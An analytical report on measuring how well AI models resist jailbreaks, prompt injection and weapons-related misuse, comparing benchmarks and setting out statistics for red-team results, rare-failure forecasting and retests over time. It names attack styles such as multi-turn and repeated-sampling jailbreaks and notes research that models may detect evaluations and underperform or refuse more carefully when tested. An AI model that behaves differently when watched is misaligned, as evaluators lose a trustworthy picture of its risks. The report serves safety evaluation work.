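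Some of the single-turn failures may also reflect developers' policies more than weak safeguards. Hate speech, profanity and specialised advice had the most failures. FAR.AI built *ClearHarm*, a dataset of plainly harmful requests, partly because other benchmarks contain many requests that a developer may reasonably allow its model to answer, such as those for medical advice.

Cisco recommends that companies hold back a new version of a model if it does more than 3 points worse on any of the three techniques or three content types that cause the most failures. That threshold is too tight for small samples. Suppose a technique has 100 test prompts and a true success rate of 10% in both rounds. The measured rate would still rise by 3 points or more about a quarter of the time, so companies would need many more prompts for each technique. Cisco's other rule, to review by hand any model whose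 two rates differ by more than 15 points, would flag more than half of the models Cisco tested.

*No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reported that Cisco's researchers had obtained information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates of up to 88%. The highest rate in the May study was also 88%. The two figures may come from the same data, so the July report should not count as independent confirmation.

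### Gray Swan's private questions

In its tracker, Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt gets a model to help with a chemical or biological weapon. These tests cover 54 models. The newest results, from November 2026, include chemical and biological rates of 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. A determined attacker would try more than once, and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

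Gray Swan keeps its benchmark questions private so that developers can't train on them. It collects attacks through public contests, which had tested 147 models by December. People competing for prizes probably write better attacks than a researcher would. But after a contest ends, its attacks become a fixed set, which may make newer models look more resistant than they are.

The tracker has 17 benchmarks, and not all measure safeguards against misuse. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with no attacker. Another covers prompt injection, the technique behind agent hijacking. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best on that benchmark, where attackers compromised it within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time.

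Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, including ones it may have to rank publicly. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for the public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. NVIDIA helped to develop 12 of the benchmarks and also makes the Nemotron models that Gray Swan tests. There is no sign that this helped Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which did worst on prompt injection, at 94.3% within 15 attacks.

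A different conflict of interest arose the day after the launch, when Gray Swan added results on version 2.0 of its prompt injection benchmark for a variant of the same Nemotron model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently hardened with Gray Swan's own technology. If the variant does well, outsiders should repeat the test with attacks from someone else, because a company that writes both the defence and the test can unintentionally fit one to the other.

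### What a false refusal costs

The Safety Index is the only one of these regimes whose main score falls when a model refuses harmless requests. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the score as a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones answered, with more weight on refusals.

Combining refusals of harmful requests and answers to harmless ones into a single index can reverse a ranking based on refusals alone. For example, an index might count refusals twice as much as harmless answers. A model that refuses 96% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones would then score (2 × 96 + 80)/3 = 91, while one that refuses 90% and answers 98% would score (2 × 90 + 98)/3 = 93. The second model ranks first on the index, although harmful requests succeed against it two and a half times as often. Both rankings are correct,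 because the refusal rate measures only resistance to harmful requests and the index also measures willingness to answer harmless ones.

The index combines four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. One of the public evaluations comes from *FORTRESS* (2025), which criticised existing benchmarks for paying too little attention to national security. The first version of the index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, including child abuse, self-harm, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is often a matter of judgement. This avoids much of the problem with profanity and medical advice. Artificial Analysis plans to add subtler harms and more sophisticated attacks later, and scores from before and after that change will not be comparable.

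Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but it runs open-weight models locally without separate safety classifiers. This is a sensible way to imitate an attacker, but the results are less useful to a company that plans to put its own classifier in front of the model.

Public questions make the index easier to check and to train for. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) reports that NVIDIA and Microsoft wrote the list of risks that Artificial Analysis built into the index. NVIDIA also released tools that combine the same definitions with tests and further training to help developers find and repair weaknesses. A model repaired with these tools should score better on the index, but only adaptive attacks would show how far the repairs protect against anything outside it. Cisco and Gray Swan,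 which both sell security services, are among the partners that supported the work on the risk list.

### 132 failures out of 134

Tech Against Terrorism gave each model 627 requests that a terrorist planning an attack would need answered. The National reports that 81 models gave a complete answer, 51 gave useful advice and two passed provisionally. Nearly every model falls into one of the first two groups, so these results give little basis for judging which models are safer than others.

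The failures may look worse than they are. If one usable answer was enough to fail, a model that gave usable answers to one request in 200 would have failed a test of 627 requests 96% of the time (1 − 0.995^627). A model that answered half the requests would also have failed.

The survey does show how much the wording of a request matters. Models gave a usable response in just under 2% of cases when the user claimed to be a terrorist planning an atrocity, and in 16.9% when the user claimed to be a safety researcher. Two regimes that ask for the same information but introduce the user differently could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of almost nine. They could also rank the models differently, if the user's claimed identity affects some models more than others.

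Tech Against Terrorism has an interest in the subject too, since it wants governments to back safety benchmarks, including its own.

AILuminate avoids part of the wording problem by comparing each model with itself. MLCommons measures how often a model responds safely to harmful prompts, then measures it again when the prompts contain jailbreaks. The difference shows how much jailbreaks reduce a model's safety, but ranking models by it can mislead. If one model's unsafe responses rise from 1% to 21% and another's from 40% to 50%, the second has the smaller increase but still responds unsafely much more often, with or without jailbreaks.

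### How far do the rankings agree?

None of the models that Help Net Security names from Cisco's study appears on FAR.AI's leaderboard, so a rank correlation between models can't be computed. Four developers appear in both, and the table ranks them from strongest to weakest by Cisco's multi-turn results and by the costs behind *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

| Developer | Models (Cisco; FAR.AI) | Cisco rank | FAR.AI rank |
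|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude models; Claude Fable 5 | 1 | Tied for 1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4; GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | Tied for 1 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro; Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 3 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off; Grok 4.5 | 4 | 4 |

Kendall's rank correlation takes every pair of competitors, subtracts the pairs on which two rankings disagree from the pairs on which they agree, and divides by the total number of pairs. Four developers make six pairs. The rankings agree on five, and FAR.AI's tie between Anthropic and OpenAI counts as neither, so the correlation is

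(5 − 0)/6 = 0.83,

which is the highest value possible with that tie.

If Cisco's order were random, it would agree with FAR.AI's on all five pairs one time in 12. The result also depends on Grok's reasoning setting. With reasoning on, the success rate of attacks on Grok falls below 48%, which ranks Grok ahead of Gemini. The rankings then agree on four pairs and disagree on one, so the correlation drops to (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5. At most, we can conclude that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have stronger protection against jailbreaks than Google and xAI under two quite different tests.

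Gray Swan's newest results also put OpenAI's models ahead of Google's on chemical and biological misuse. On prompt injection, though, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon took the top two places. Combining these results into one ranking of developers by safety would be a mistake.

Gray Swan's misuse tests and the Safety Index cover 54 and 56 models, so they probably share enough models for a proper rank correlation. Researchers should calculate it separately for closed and open-weight models, because Artificial Analysis tests the two groups differently. In a combined calculation, a high correlation might only mean that both sets of tests give open-weight models worse scores. Agreement would also be less impressive than it looked, because Gray Swan supported the risk list behind the index, and the general risks in Gray Swan's own tracker follow nearly the same five headings.

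Two of Gray Swan's tests rank the same model as weakest but give very different success rates. In a contest in November 2026, 11.4% of attempts on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded, the highest rate among 24 models. If every attempt had an 11.4% chance of success, 84% of attackers would succeed within 15 attempts. Most of the gap between 11.4% and the 94.3% from the prompt injection benchmark could therefore come from counting success per attempt in one test and within 15 attempts in the other.

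### Different weaknesses, or a bad measurement?

Two rankings may disagree because the models have different weaknesses. A model might recognise a dangerous request in a single message but miss it when an attacker spreads it across ten, in which case both rankings are right. The rankings may also disagree because at least one of the tests measures badly, with too few requests, a poor judge or requests that some developers have trained on.

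Researchers can check for random error by running each regime twice with fresh requests. The correlation between the two runs is the regime's reliability, R. If two regimes have reliabilities R₁ and R₂, random error shrinks the correlation between them to about

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂).

If the two regimes have reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, we would expect an observed correlation of only √(0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.73 even if they measure exactly the same weakness. An observed value of 0.7 would therefore be no reason to think that they measure different things. A value of 0.3 would imply a true correlation of about 0.4, so random error alone could not explain the low correlation.

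A test can be highly reliable even with a bad judge, since a judge that always mislabels fiction as a refusal will make the same error in both runs. To find such errors, researchers can give one regime's responses to the other regime's judge and have people label the cases where the judges disagree. If the order of the models changes when only the judge changes, at least one judge's labels are producing a bad ranking. If people confirm the labels and the order changes only with the attacks, the models probably have different weaknesses.

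Cisco could use a similar test to resolve the Nova puzzle. It would start each conversation with one of the single-turn messages and continue after a refusal. The success rate could not fall below the single-turn rate, and any increase would measure how often Nova complies after first refusing.

The most convincing evidence would come from a test outside both regimes. Researchers could fix the two rankings in advance, then have new experts attack the same models with equal budgets and see which ranking better predicts their success. That ranking might still be the less accurate one for predicting novices' success.

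### Choosing a test for a decision

A company that wants a customer chatbot should start with the Safety Index, because a model that refuses ordinary customers' requests is of little use. It should then look at multi-turn results for the exact settings it plans to use. If the company wants an agent to read its email, the prompt injection results matter more, because the user is then the victim of the attack rather than the attacker.

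A company that hosts an open-weight model itself can reasonably start with results from tests without extra classifiers. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, says such companies want to know whether the model behaves reasonably by default. Companies that add a classifier need to test it together with the model and measure how many harmless requests it blocks.

A developer deciding whether to release a model that could help with biological weapons needs adaptive attacks by experts, and a record of how much effort those attacks took, as well as a public leaderboard ranking. A model may have a universal jailbreak even if single attempts to break its safeguards rarely succeed. Private benchmark questions also help, because good results on them are harder to get by training on the test.

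Governments considering rules for open-weight models face a threat that rankings of the original models don't cover, which is that people can remove the safety training. Tech Against Terrorism also tested 13 models altered in this way, and all 13 failed. The group wants developers to test, before releasing a model, how hard its safety training is to remove, and to publish the results.

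## What does a test that finds nothing prove?

If a red team runs 1,000 attacks against a safeguard and none succeeds, the true attack success rate may still be above 0%. A safeguard that fails against one attack in 10,000 would pass the same test about 90% of the time.

### The rule of three

Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave doctors a simple way to interpret such results in 1983. Let p be the probability that a single attack succeeds. If the attacks are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result, meaning one with no successes, would have only a 5% chance:

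(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If 1,000 attacks all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true success rate is 0.3%. With a higher rate, the test would have found at least one success more than 95% of the time. But an attacker who makes another 1,000 attempts against a safeguard with a true rate of 0.3% has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

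*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three when some surgeons were reporting series of endoscopic operations with no deaths or complications. The paper limited the rule to samples of more than 30, where the approximation is good. At exactly 30, the rule gives an upper limit of 10% and the full formula gives 9.5%.

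A common way to calculate margins of error, drawing many new samples from the test's own results, doesn't work when no attack succeeds. Every sample drawn from 100 failed attacks contains 100 failed attacks, so the interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 0%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of repeated jailbreak attempts, gives an exact upper bound of 3.6% for such a case. The rule of three gives 3% for 100 trials. The higher figure is consistent with an interval that allows 2.5% for error on each side.

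The bound is also a poor estimate of how often attacks will succeed. If one safeguard has withstood 100 attacks and another 1,000, their bounds are 3% and 0.3%, but the tenfold difference comes entirely from the size of the tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using 95% bounds to be conservative can backfire when people reuse them in later decisions. It recommends starting from what is already known about the risk and carrying the full uncertainty into those decisions. This is harder for a new safeguard, because experts may start from very different estimates.

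### Which attacks does the bound cover?

The rule of three applies to the population from which the testers drew their attacks at random. FAR.AI's random searches, which found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models, drew from the 100 million or more combinations of the toolkit's building blocks. A success rate of 0.3% would still leave at least 300,000 working combinations. The bound doesn't cover attacks that use a technique missing from the toolkit.

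If testers choose attacks by hand, the attacks may not be a sample from any clear population. Anthropic's crowd workers never asked the chatbot to play a malevolent character, and no number of attacks of the usual kinds would have put an upper limit on the success rate of that attack.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that for benchmarks, too, a clean result puts an upper limit on the risk from real use only if the test prompts represent real use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But most users aren't attackers, so this doesn't show how well the benchmarks represent real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

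### What 520 clean prompts can rule out

Kaur's paper is a preprint by a single author at the research group of APIsec, a security company. Its main tool is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is under two hypotheses. Suppose a model gives harmful help on either 0.1% or 0.05% of prompts, and it gives none in a test of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench. The chance of that result is 0.999^520 = 59.4% at the higher rate and 0.9995^520 = 77.1% at the lower. The likelihood ratio is

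0.594/0.771 = 0.77.

A ratio of 1 would mean the test provided no evidence. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should now give the higher rate a probability of 44%.

A test that finds no harmful answers is much more informative about common harms than rare ones. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts, the chance that it passes a test of 299 prompts without a single harmful answer is 0.99^299 = 4.95%. A test of that size therefore keeps the chance of falsely certifying such a model below 5%. The rule of three, solved for the number of prompts, gives nearly the same test size (3/0.01 = 300).

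| True harm rate | Chance of 520 clean prompts | Prompts needed to keep false certification below 5% | Clean prompts needed to favour half that rate by 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. A set that size is big enough to test for harms that occur at a rate of 1% but far too small for harms at 0.01%. How much evidence a developer needs also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and starts with even odds, a test that finds no harms must favour the safer hypothesis by 100 to 1. That takes 915 prompts at a harm rate of 1% and 92,097 at 0.01%.

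The algebra is correct, and Kaur does not claim that it is new. But a test that fails most bad models may also fail most acceptable ones. If a harm rate of 0.5% is acceptable, a model with that rate has only a 22% chance of answering 299 prompts without a harmful answer.

Kaur argues that a clean run is stronger evidence than a single observed failure when harm is common enough. This headline conclusion is also easy to misread. With 520 prompts and harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1, and a run with exactly one harmful answer favours it by about 7 to 1. Both results favour the lower rate because about five harmful answers would be expected at 1%, and two or three at 0.5%. The clean run is therefore stronger evidence for the same conclusion, and doesn't outweigh evidence against the model. Kaur explains in the body of the paper, but not in the abstract,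 that a single failure can favour the lower rate.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more prompts than certifying either. Kaur calculates that each model must be tested on about 3,700 prompts for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. AdvBench has far fewer prompts, so a developer who ran it in two successive years would probably miss such an improvement.

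### What is a failed attack worth?

More prompts are not the only way to make a clean result informative. The same calculation works for a whole red-team campaign, in which testers adapt each attack to what they have learned. Let q₁ be the chance that the campaign succeeds against a weak safeguard, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a strong one. After a failed campaign, the likelihood ratio of weak to strong is

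(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

In Kaur's example, the campaign would succeed 90% of the time against a weak safeguard and 10% of the time against a strong one. A failure is therefore one-ninth as likely with a weak safeguard as with a strong one (0.1/0.9 = 1/9). If the two kinds of safeguard seemed equally likely beforehand, a failure lowers the probability that this one is weak from 50% to 10%.

Kaur measures this evidence in bits, where each bit halves or doubles the odds. One failed campaign provides log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. A developer would need about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts to get as much evidence when the two harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

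| Campaign | Success against a weak safeguard | Success against a strong safeguard | Evidence from one failure | Probability that the safeguard is weak, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating | 90% | 10% | 3.17 bits | 10% |
| Breaks nearly everything | 90% | 85% | 0.58 bits | 40% |
| Does equally well against both | 90% | 90% | 0 bits | 50% |
| Beginners | 5% | 1% | 0.06 bits | 49% |

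All these success rates are invented, the first three by Kaur. The campaign that breaks nearly everything defeats weak safeguards as often as the discriminating campaign does, but five of its failures provide less evidence than one failure by the discriminating campaign. A failed attack is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against a weak safeguard and failed against a strong one. An attack success rate alone can't show whether that is true, because it covers only the system under test.

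A tester's skill makes a failed attack more informative, up to a point. In the earlier example with two safeguards, a failure by the expert provides almost as much evidence as failures by four novices. But if the expert had unlimited time and eventually broke both safeguards, success would not distinguish them. Organisers can adjust the budget until testers usually break the weak safeguard and usually run out of time against the strong one.

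### A known-weak system as a check on the testers

To estimate q₁, the organisers can have testers from the same pool attack a system known to be weak, under the same rules and with the same budget. Scientists call this a *positive control*. If nine out of ten testers break the control and none of another ten break the new safeguard, the organisers have good evidence that the new safeguard is stronger. If only one breaks the control, the new safeguard may have survived just because the testers were poor.

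The control should be about as weak as the safeguard the organisers want to rule out. A model with no safeguards is a bad choice, because even beginners will break it, and their success won't show whether they could break a mediocre classifier. An older version of the same classifier would be better, provided the testers haven't attacked it before. They also shouldn't know which system is the control, or they may try less hard on it.

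A small control group leaves a lot of uncertainty. With nine successes in ten, the 95% interval for q₁ runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. If q₁ is 55% and q₀ is still 10%, a failed campaign provides one bit of evidence instead of 3.17. Estimating q₀ is harder, since the organisers need a safeguard they already have reason to consider strong. Kaur suggests assuming a high value when q₀ is unknown, which gives a conservative estimate of the evidence. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them.

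Anthropic's bounty programme accidentally provided a rough control. The bounty hunters who found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage system had found some for the old classifier design, though under different rules. But experts outside the bounty did break the two-stage system, so even a successful control supports conclusions only about similar testers with similar budgets.

### From a thousand attempts to a million

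A safeguard in public use faces many more attempts than any red team can make. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculate the chance that at least one of n queries gets a harmful answer as

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ),

where p₁ is the chance that the first query succeeds, and so on. If every query has a chance of one in 100,000, the combined chance is 1% after 1,000 queries, 63% after 100,000 and over 99.99% after a million.

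A few real queries often account for most of the risk. Jones and colleagues therefore try to use a small test to predict how dangerous the worst query in a much larger deployment will be. They estimate each query's chance of producing the harmful output, either by asking it repeatedly or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to a particular answer. These probabilities are informative even if no harmful answer appears in the test. They then convert each probability p into the score −ln(−ln p), plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and extend a straight line through them.

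Suppose the most dangerous query in 100 has a 0.001% chance of success, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance. These probabilities are 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, so the exponent shrinks to 0.6 times its size. On the straight line, every tenfold increase in queries shrinks the exponent by the same factor. The most dangerous query in 10,000 would therefore have a 1.6% chance of success (10^−1.8), and the most dangerous in 100,000 would have an 8% chance (10^−1.08).

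Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using older Claude models. In each test, they used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual probability 72% of the time. The average error on a logarithmic scale was still a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been far larger. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

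The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many queries from a cheap attacker model and fewer from an expensive one. The researchers picked the better option 63% of the time, and 79% when the two options' results differed by a factor of more than 100.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method for predicting how many harmful requests will eventually succeed if they are tried repeatedly. The researchers made 100 attempts at each of 159 requests and used the results to predict the success rate after 1,000. A naive prediction assumes that a request that failed 100 times will always fail. In one of their tests, which made random changes to letters and capitals, about 77% of requests to GPT-4.1-mini had succeeded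 after 100 attempts and 93% after 1,000, so about two-thirds of the requests that had failed 100 times succeeded with more attempts.

Feng and colleagues assume that the success probabilities of different requests follow a flexible curve called a Beta distribution. When N is large, this gives

share unbroken after N attempts = share unbroken after n attempts × (n/N)^α,

where α comes from the results of the first n attempts. The share shrinks slowly because the easy requests break early and the hard ones remain. In the GPT-4.1-mini test, the predicted success rate of 89% implies an α of about one-third, which means that ten times as many attempts roughly halve the unbroken share. Across all their tests, the average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the naive method.

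A developer with access to the model's internals can also make rare failures more common and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this by altering the model's activations to create an unsafe version. If the real model produces a harmful output with a probability of one in ten million, and the unsafe version produces it with a probability of one in 100, each appearance in the unsafe version's samples counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. This requires far fewer samples than waiting for the real model to fail. The method still measures only the risk from the queries the developer has chosen.

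### When can the trend be extended?

The forecast by Jones and colleagues assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt to the model. It also assumes that the highest scores keep following the line. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) adds that the test must include the kinds of queries that will turn out to be most dangerous.

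In one experiment, a small model had to keep a password secret. An optimising program made only 0.32% of the attempts to extract it. A test of 44 attempts usually included none of these attacks, while a simulated deployment of 891 usually included at least one. A line fitted to the test results therefore described only the milder attacks. The same could happen when a new class of jailbreak appears after a safeguard's release.

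Schwarzer and Niekum built that experiment to make the forecast fail, but the forecast also failed on real prompts. They took user prompts marked as toxic and measured the chance that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. An offensive word is a much milder harm than the ones Jones and colleagues studied, so this result doesn't tell us how large the error would be for weapons requests. But a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is.

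Predictions of repeated attempts can fail in the other direction. *Depth, Not Breadth* applied Feng and colleagues' approach to a different attack and found that a single Beta curve didn't fit. Some requests broke on nearly every attempt, others broke rarely, and many never broke in 100 attempts. It therefore added to the model a group of requests with a success probability of exactly zero. After 100 failures, we can't tell whether a request belongs to that group. A request with a success probability of one in 1,000 has a 90% chance of surviving 100 attempts, but a 63% chance of breaking in the next 1,000.

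The judge's accuracy also matters, because its false positives accumulate with the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reported that repeating unchanged requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, and 50% when a model graded the answers. An informal check by hand found a rate of 42%. Many of the refused requests therefore had a real chance of getting harmful help when repeated, but a forecast based on the cruder judge would mostly have extrapolated from its errors.

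### Are 1,000 attacks really 1,000 trials?

The rule of three counts independent attacks, and most test sets contain many variations of a few ideas. Suppose the 1,000 failed attacks came from 40 templates with 25 variations each. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of variations per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 24 × 0.1 = 3.4, so the test is worth about 294 independent attacks and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to 1%. If all the variations of a template always succeed or fail together, the test is worth only 40 attacks and the bound is about 7%.

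Kaur recommends using this correction as a rough guide and a fuller statistical model to calculate the reported bound. Kaur's reporting template lets testers estimate the correlation from the test itself, but they can't do this when every attack fails, because the results don't vary. They would then have to use an estimate from another test, such as the positive control, or assume a high correlation.

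One person's attempts are related in much the same way. A tester who sends 100 messages, each based on the response to the last, has completed one campaign, not 100 independent trials. In the biology plan described earlier, twelve testers each have up to 2,000 inputs. The developer's claim is about people, so if all twelve had failed, the bound would be 22%, meaning that more than a fifth of similar testers might still succeed. Counting the 24,000 inputs as independent trials would give a misleading bound of about 0.01%. A bound below 5% would require 59 testers without a success, and even they wouldn't be independent if they had all learned the same tricks on the same forum.

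A model that recognises a test could undermine the result, however many testers take part. Kaur cites research showing that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. A model might likewise refuse more carefully when it detects a red team. Suppose a weak model had a 50% chance of recognising the test and refusing everything until it ended. Its chance of a clean result would then be at least 50% after any number of attacks. The likelihood ratio could therefore never fall below 0.5, so even a million failed attacks would provide at most one bit of evidence against the model being weak.

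A positive control won't reveal this problem if only the new model recognises the test. The testers would break the control, conclude that their methods work, and overestimate how much their failure to break the new model proves. They can reduce the risk by using ordinary accounts and requests that look like real traffic. They can also test separate classifiers on their own, since a classifier with fixed settings is less able to change its behaviour during a test.

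## How can results from different periods be put on one scale?

Organisers can measure how good their testers are by having them attack a system known to be weak. If that system is the previous round's safeguard, the organisers also learn how much the safeguard has improved since then. They can complete the comparison by bringing back the previous round's attackers as well.

### The crossed retest

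In a crossed retest, the old and new attackers each test both the old and new safeguards under the same rules. Suppose a developer's first and second rounds both report an attack success rate of 20%, so nothing seems to have changed. The developer has kept a working copy of the old safeguard, and the new attackers beat it 60% of the time. The old attackers return and beat the new safeguard 5% of the time.

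| | Old safeguard | New safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Old attackers | 20% | 5% |
| New attackers | 60% | 20% |

Both the attackers and the safeguard have improved, but this didn't show in the published figures because the improvements cancelled out. In log-odds, the scale on which attacker skill minus safeguard strength predicts success, 60% is 0.41, 20% is −1.39 and 5% is −2.94. The new attackers succeed 60% of the time on the old safeguard and 20% on the new one, a drop of 0.41 − (−1.39) = 1.8. The old attackers go from 20% to 5%, a drop of −1.39 − (−2.94) ≈ 1.6. The safeguard therefore gained between 1.6 and 1.8 in strength, cutting each group's odds of success to about a fifth or a sixth of their previous level.

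Comparing the two groups on the same safeguard gives the attackers' gain: 1.8 on the old safeguard and 1.6 on the new one. The rate was the same in both rounds, so the attackers gained exactly as much as the safeguard did.

Three of the four rates are enough to estimate both gains, and the fourth shows whether a single scale fits. We would expect from the other three that the old attackers would beat the new safeguard 4% of the time, and the actual rate of 5% is close. If they had instead succeeded 20% of the time, the new safeguard would be no stronger than the old one against them, though still 1.8 stronger against the new attackers. This could happen if the developer had studied only the latest attacks. No single number would describe that improvement, so the developer should report the result for each group of attackers.

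The estimates are rough unless the test is large. With 100 independent attack goals in each cell, the 95% margin is about ±0.6 for the gain measured with the new attackers. For the old attackers it is about ±1.0, because a 5% rate means only five successes. If the same few testers worked on all the goals, the margins would be wider.

Testers who attack both safeguards should do so in random order, since a trick they discover on one may also work on the other. Ideally they don't know which is which. The organisers should use the same requests and the same judge for all four cells. If the requests or the judge have changed since the first round, the old result of 20% can't be used in the table, and the old attackers have to repeat that test too.

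Published attacks can make the new attackers seem more skilled than they are. People have had months to share jailbreaks for the old safeguard, and copying one takes little skill. If a third of the new attackers' successes on the old safeguard came from such jailbreaks, counting those successes as failures lowers their success rate from 60% to 40% and the safeguard's gain from 1.8 to 1.0. The true gain is probably between 1.0 and 1.8, because some of these attackers would have succeeded with a different attack.

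Old attackers are harder to preserve than old safeguards. Developers can rerun an automated attacker unchanged if someone has saved the program and the exact model behind it, but human attackers learn, forget and change jobs. Many developers will therefore be unable to test the new safeguard with the old attackers. In its hijacking exercise, CAISI compared old and new attacks on one model, and the new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. Running the new attacks on that model's predecessor as well would have shown how much the newer model had improved.

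### Five anchors and how they fail

An anchor, an element that stays the same in two rounds, provides part of this information for less money.

| Anchor | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen attack set, run beside fresh attacks | Secure storage and a little computing time | The attacks leak and developers patch them |
| Retained reference system | Hosting, and a share of the testers' hours | The provider retires the model or silently updates it |
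| Returning testers | Fees, and the effort of staying in touch | Testers learn, and the weaker ones don't come back |
| Seeded weaknesses | Engineers' time to plant and remove them | They are easier or harder to find than real weaknesses |
| Old transcripts, scored by the new judge | The judge's time | The logs are incomplete, or the new judge misreads old answers |

Testers need to run fresh attacks alongside a frozen attack set. Suppose the frozen set's success rate falls from 30% to 5% while the success rate of fresh attacks stays at 30%. The developer may have only patched the old attacks, or the safeguard and the testers may both have improved. The testers would need a second anchor, such as a reference system, to tell which happened.

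A frozen set is also hard to keep secret, because every attack run on a developer's own service ends up in its logs. An outside team could divide its attacks at random into sealed batches, then use one new batch and one old batch in each round. If 25% of the new batch succeeds but only 5% of the old one, the developer has probably patched its safeguards against the old batch. The team can then stop using that batch as an anchor, though the team will eventually run out of sealed batches.

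Commercial models make poor reference systems because outsiders can't stop a provider from changing them. An open-weight model behind a saved copy of an old classifier can last much longer if someone keeps the weights, settings and software. Before each round, the team can send a few hundred old inputs through the classifier and compare the scores with the saved ones. If the scores differ, the system has changed. Testing the reference system takes more effort than maintaining it. The biology plan has 480 hours of testing, so using a quarter of them on a reference system would leave 360 hours for finding new weaknesses.

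A reference system stops being useful once every tester can break it. The organisers then need a stronger one, and they should use both systems in one round before retiring the old one. Each handover adds uncertainty. If each has an independent margin of error of ±0.6, four handovers have a combined margin of ±1.2, so a small improvement over many years may be impossible to detect.

The average success rate can change depending on which testers return, even if none of them improves. Suppose five testers each succeed 10% of the time and five succeed 30% of the time, for an average of 20%. If only the better five return, the average rises to 30% against the same safeguard. Organisers should compare the returning testers' results with their own earlier results, not with the whole group's. They should also ask the returning testers to attack the reference system again, to see how much they have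 learned. Some of the improvement there may come from knowing that system, so new testers should attack it too.

Seeded weaknesses are ones that an engineer deliberately adds to a test copy of the safeguard, so that the organisers know how many there are to find. Suppose testers find eight of ten seeded weaknesses and four real ones. They seem to find about 80% of what is there, which suggests that there are 4/0.8 = 5 real weaknesses in total. In the next round, they again find four real weaknesses but only four of the ten seeded ones. The estimate rises to 4/0.4 = 10, so about six real weaknesses remain undiscovered, compared with one in the earlier round. A report that counted only the real weaknesses found would not show this difference, because the count is four in both rounds.

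This calculation assumes that planted and real weaknesses are equally hard to find, but an engineer may unintentionally plant obvious ones. The engineer must also keep the planted weaknesses out of the public version.

US airports use seeded items to test X-ray operators. According to HSToday, the machines display fictional guns or explosives on images of real bags. The idea is sound, but it produced little information about national trends. FEDweek reported that software problems left the airports' data incomplete, and that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had not analysed the results it did have at the national level.

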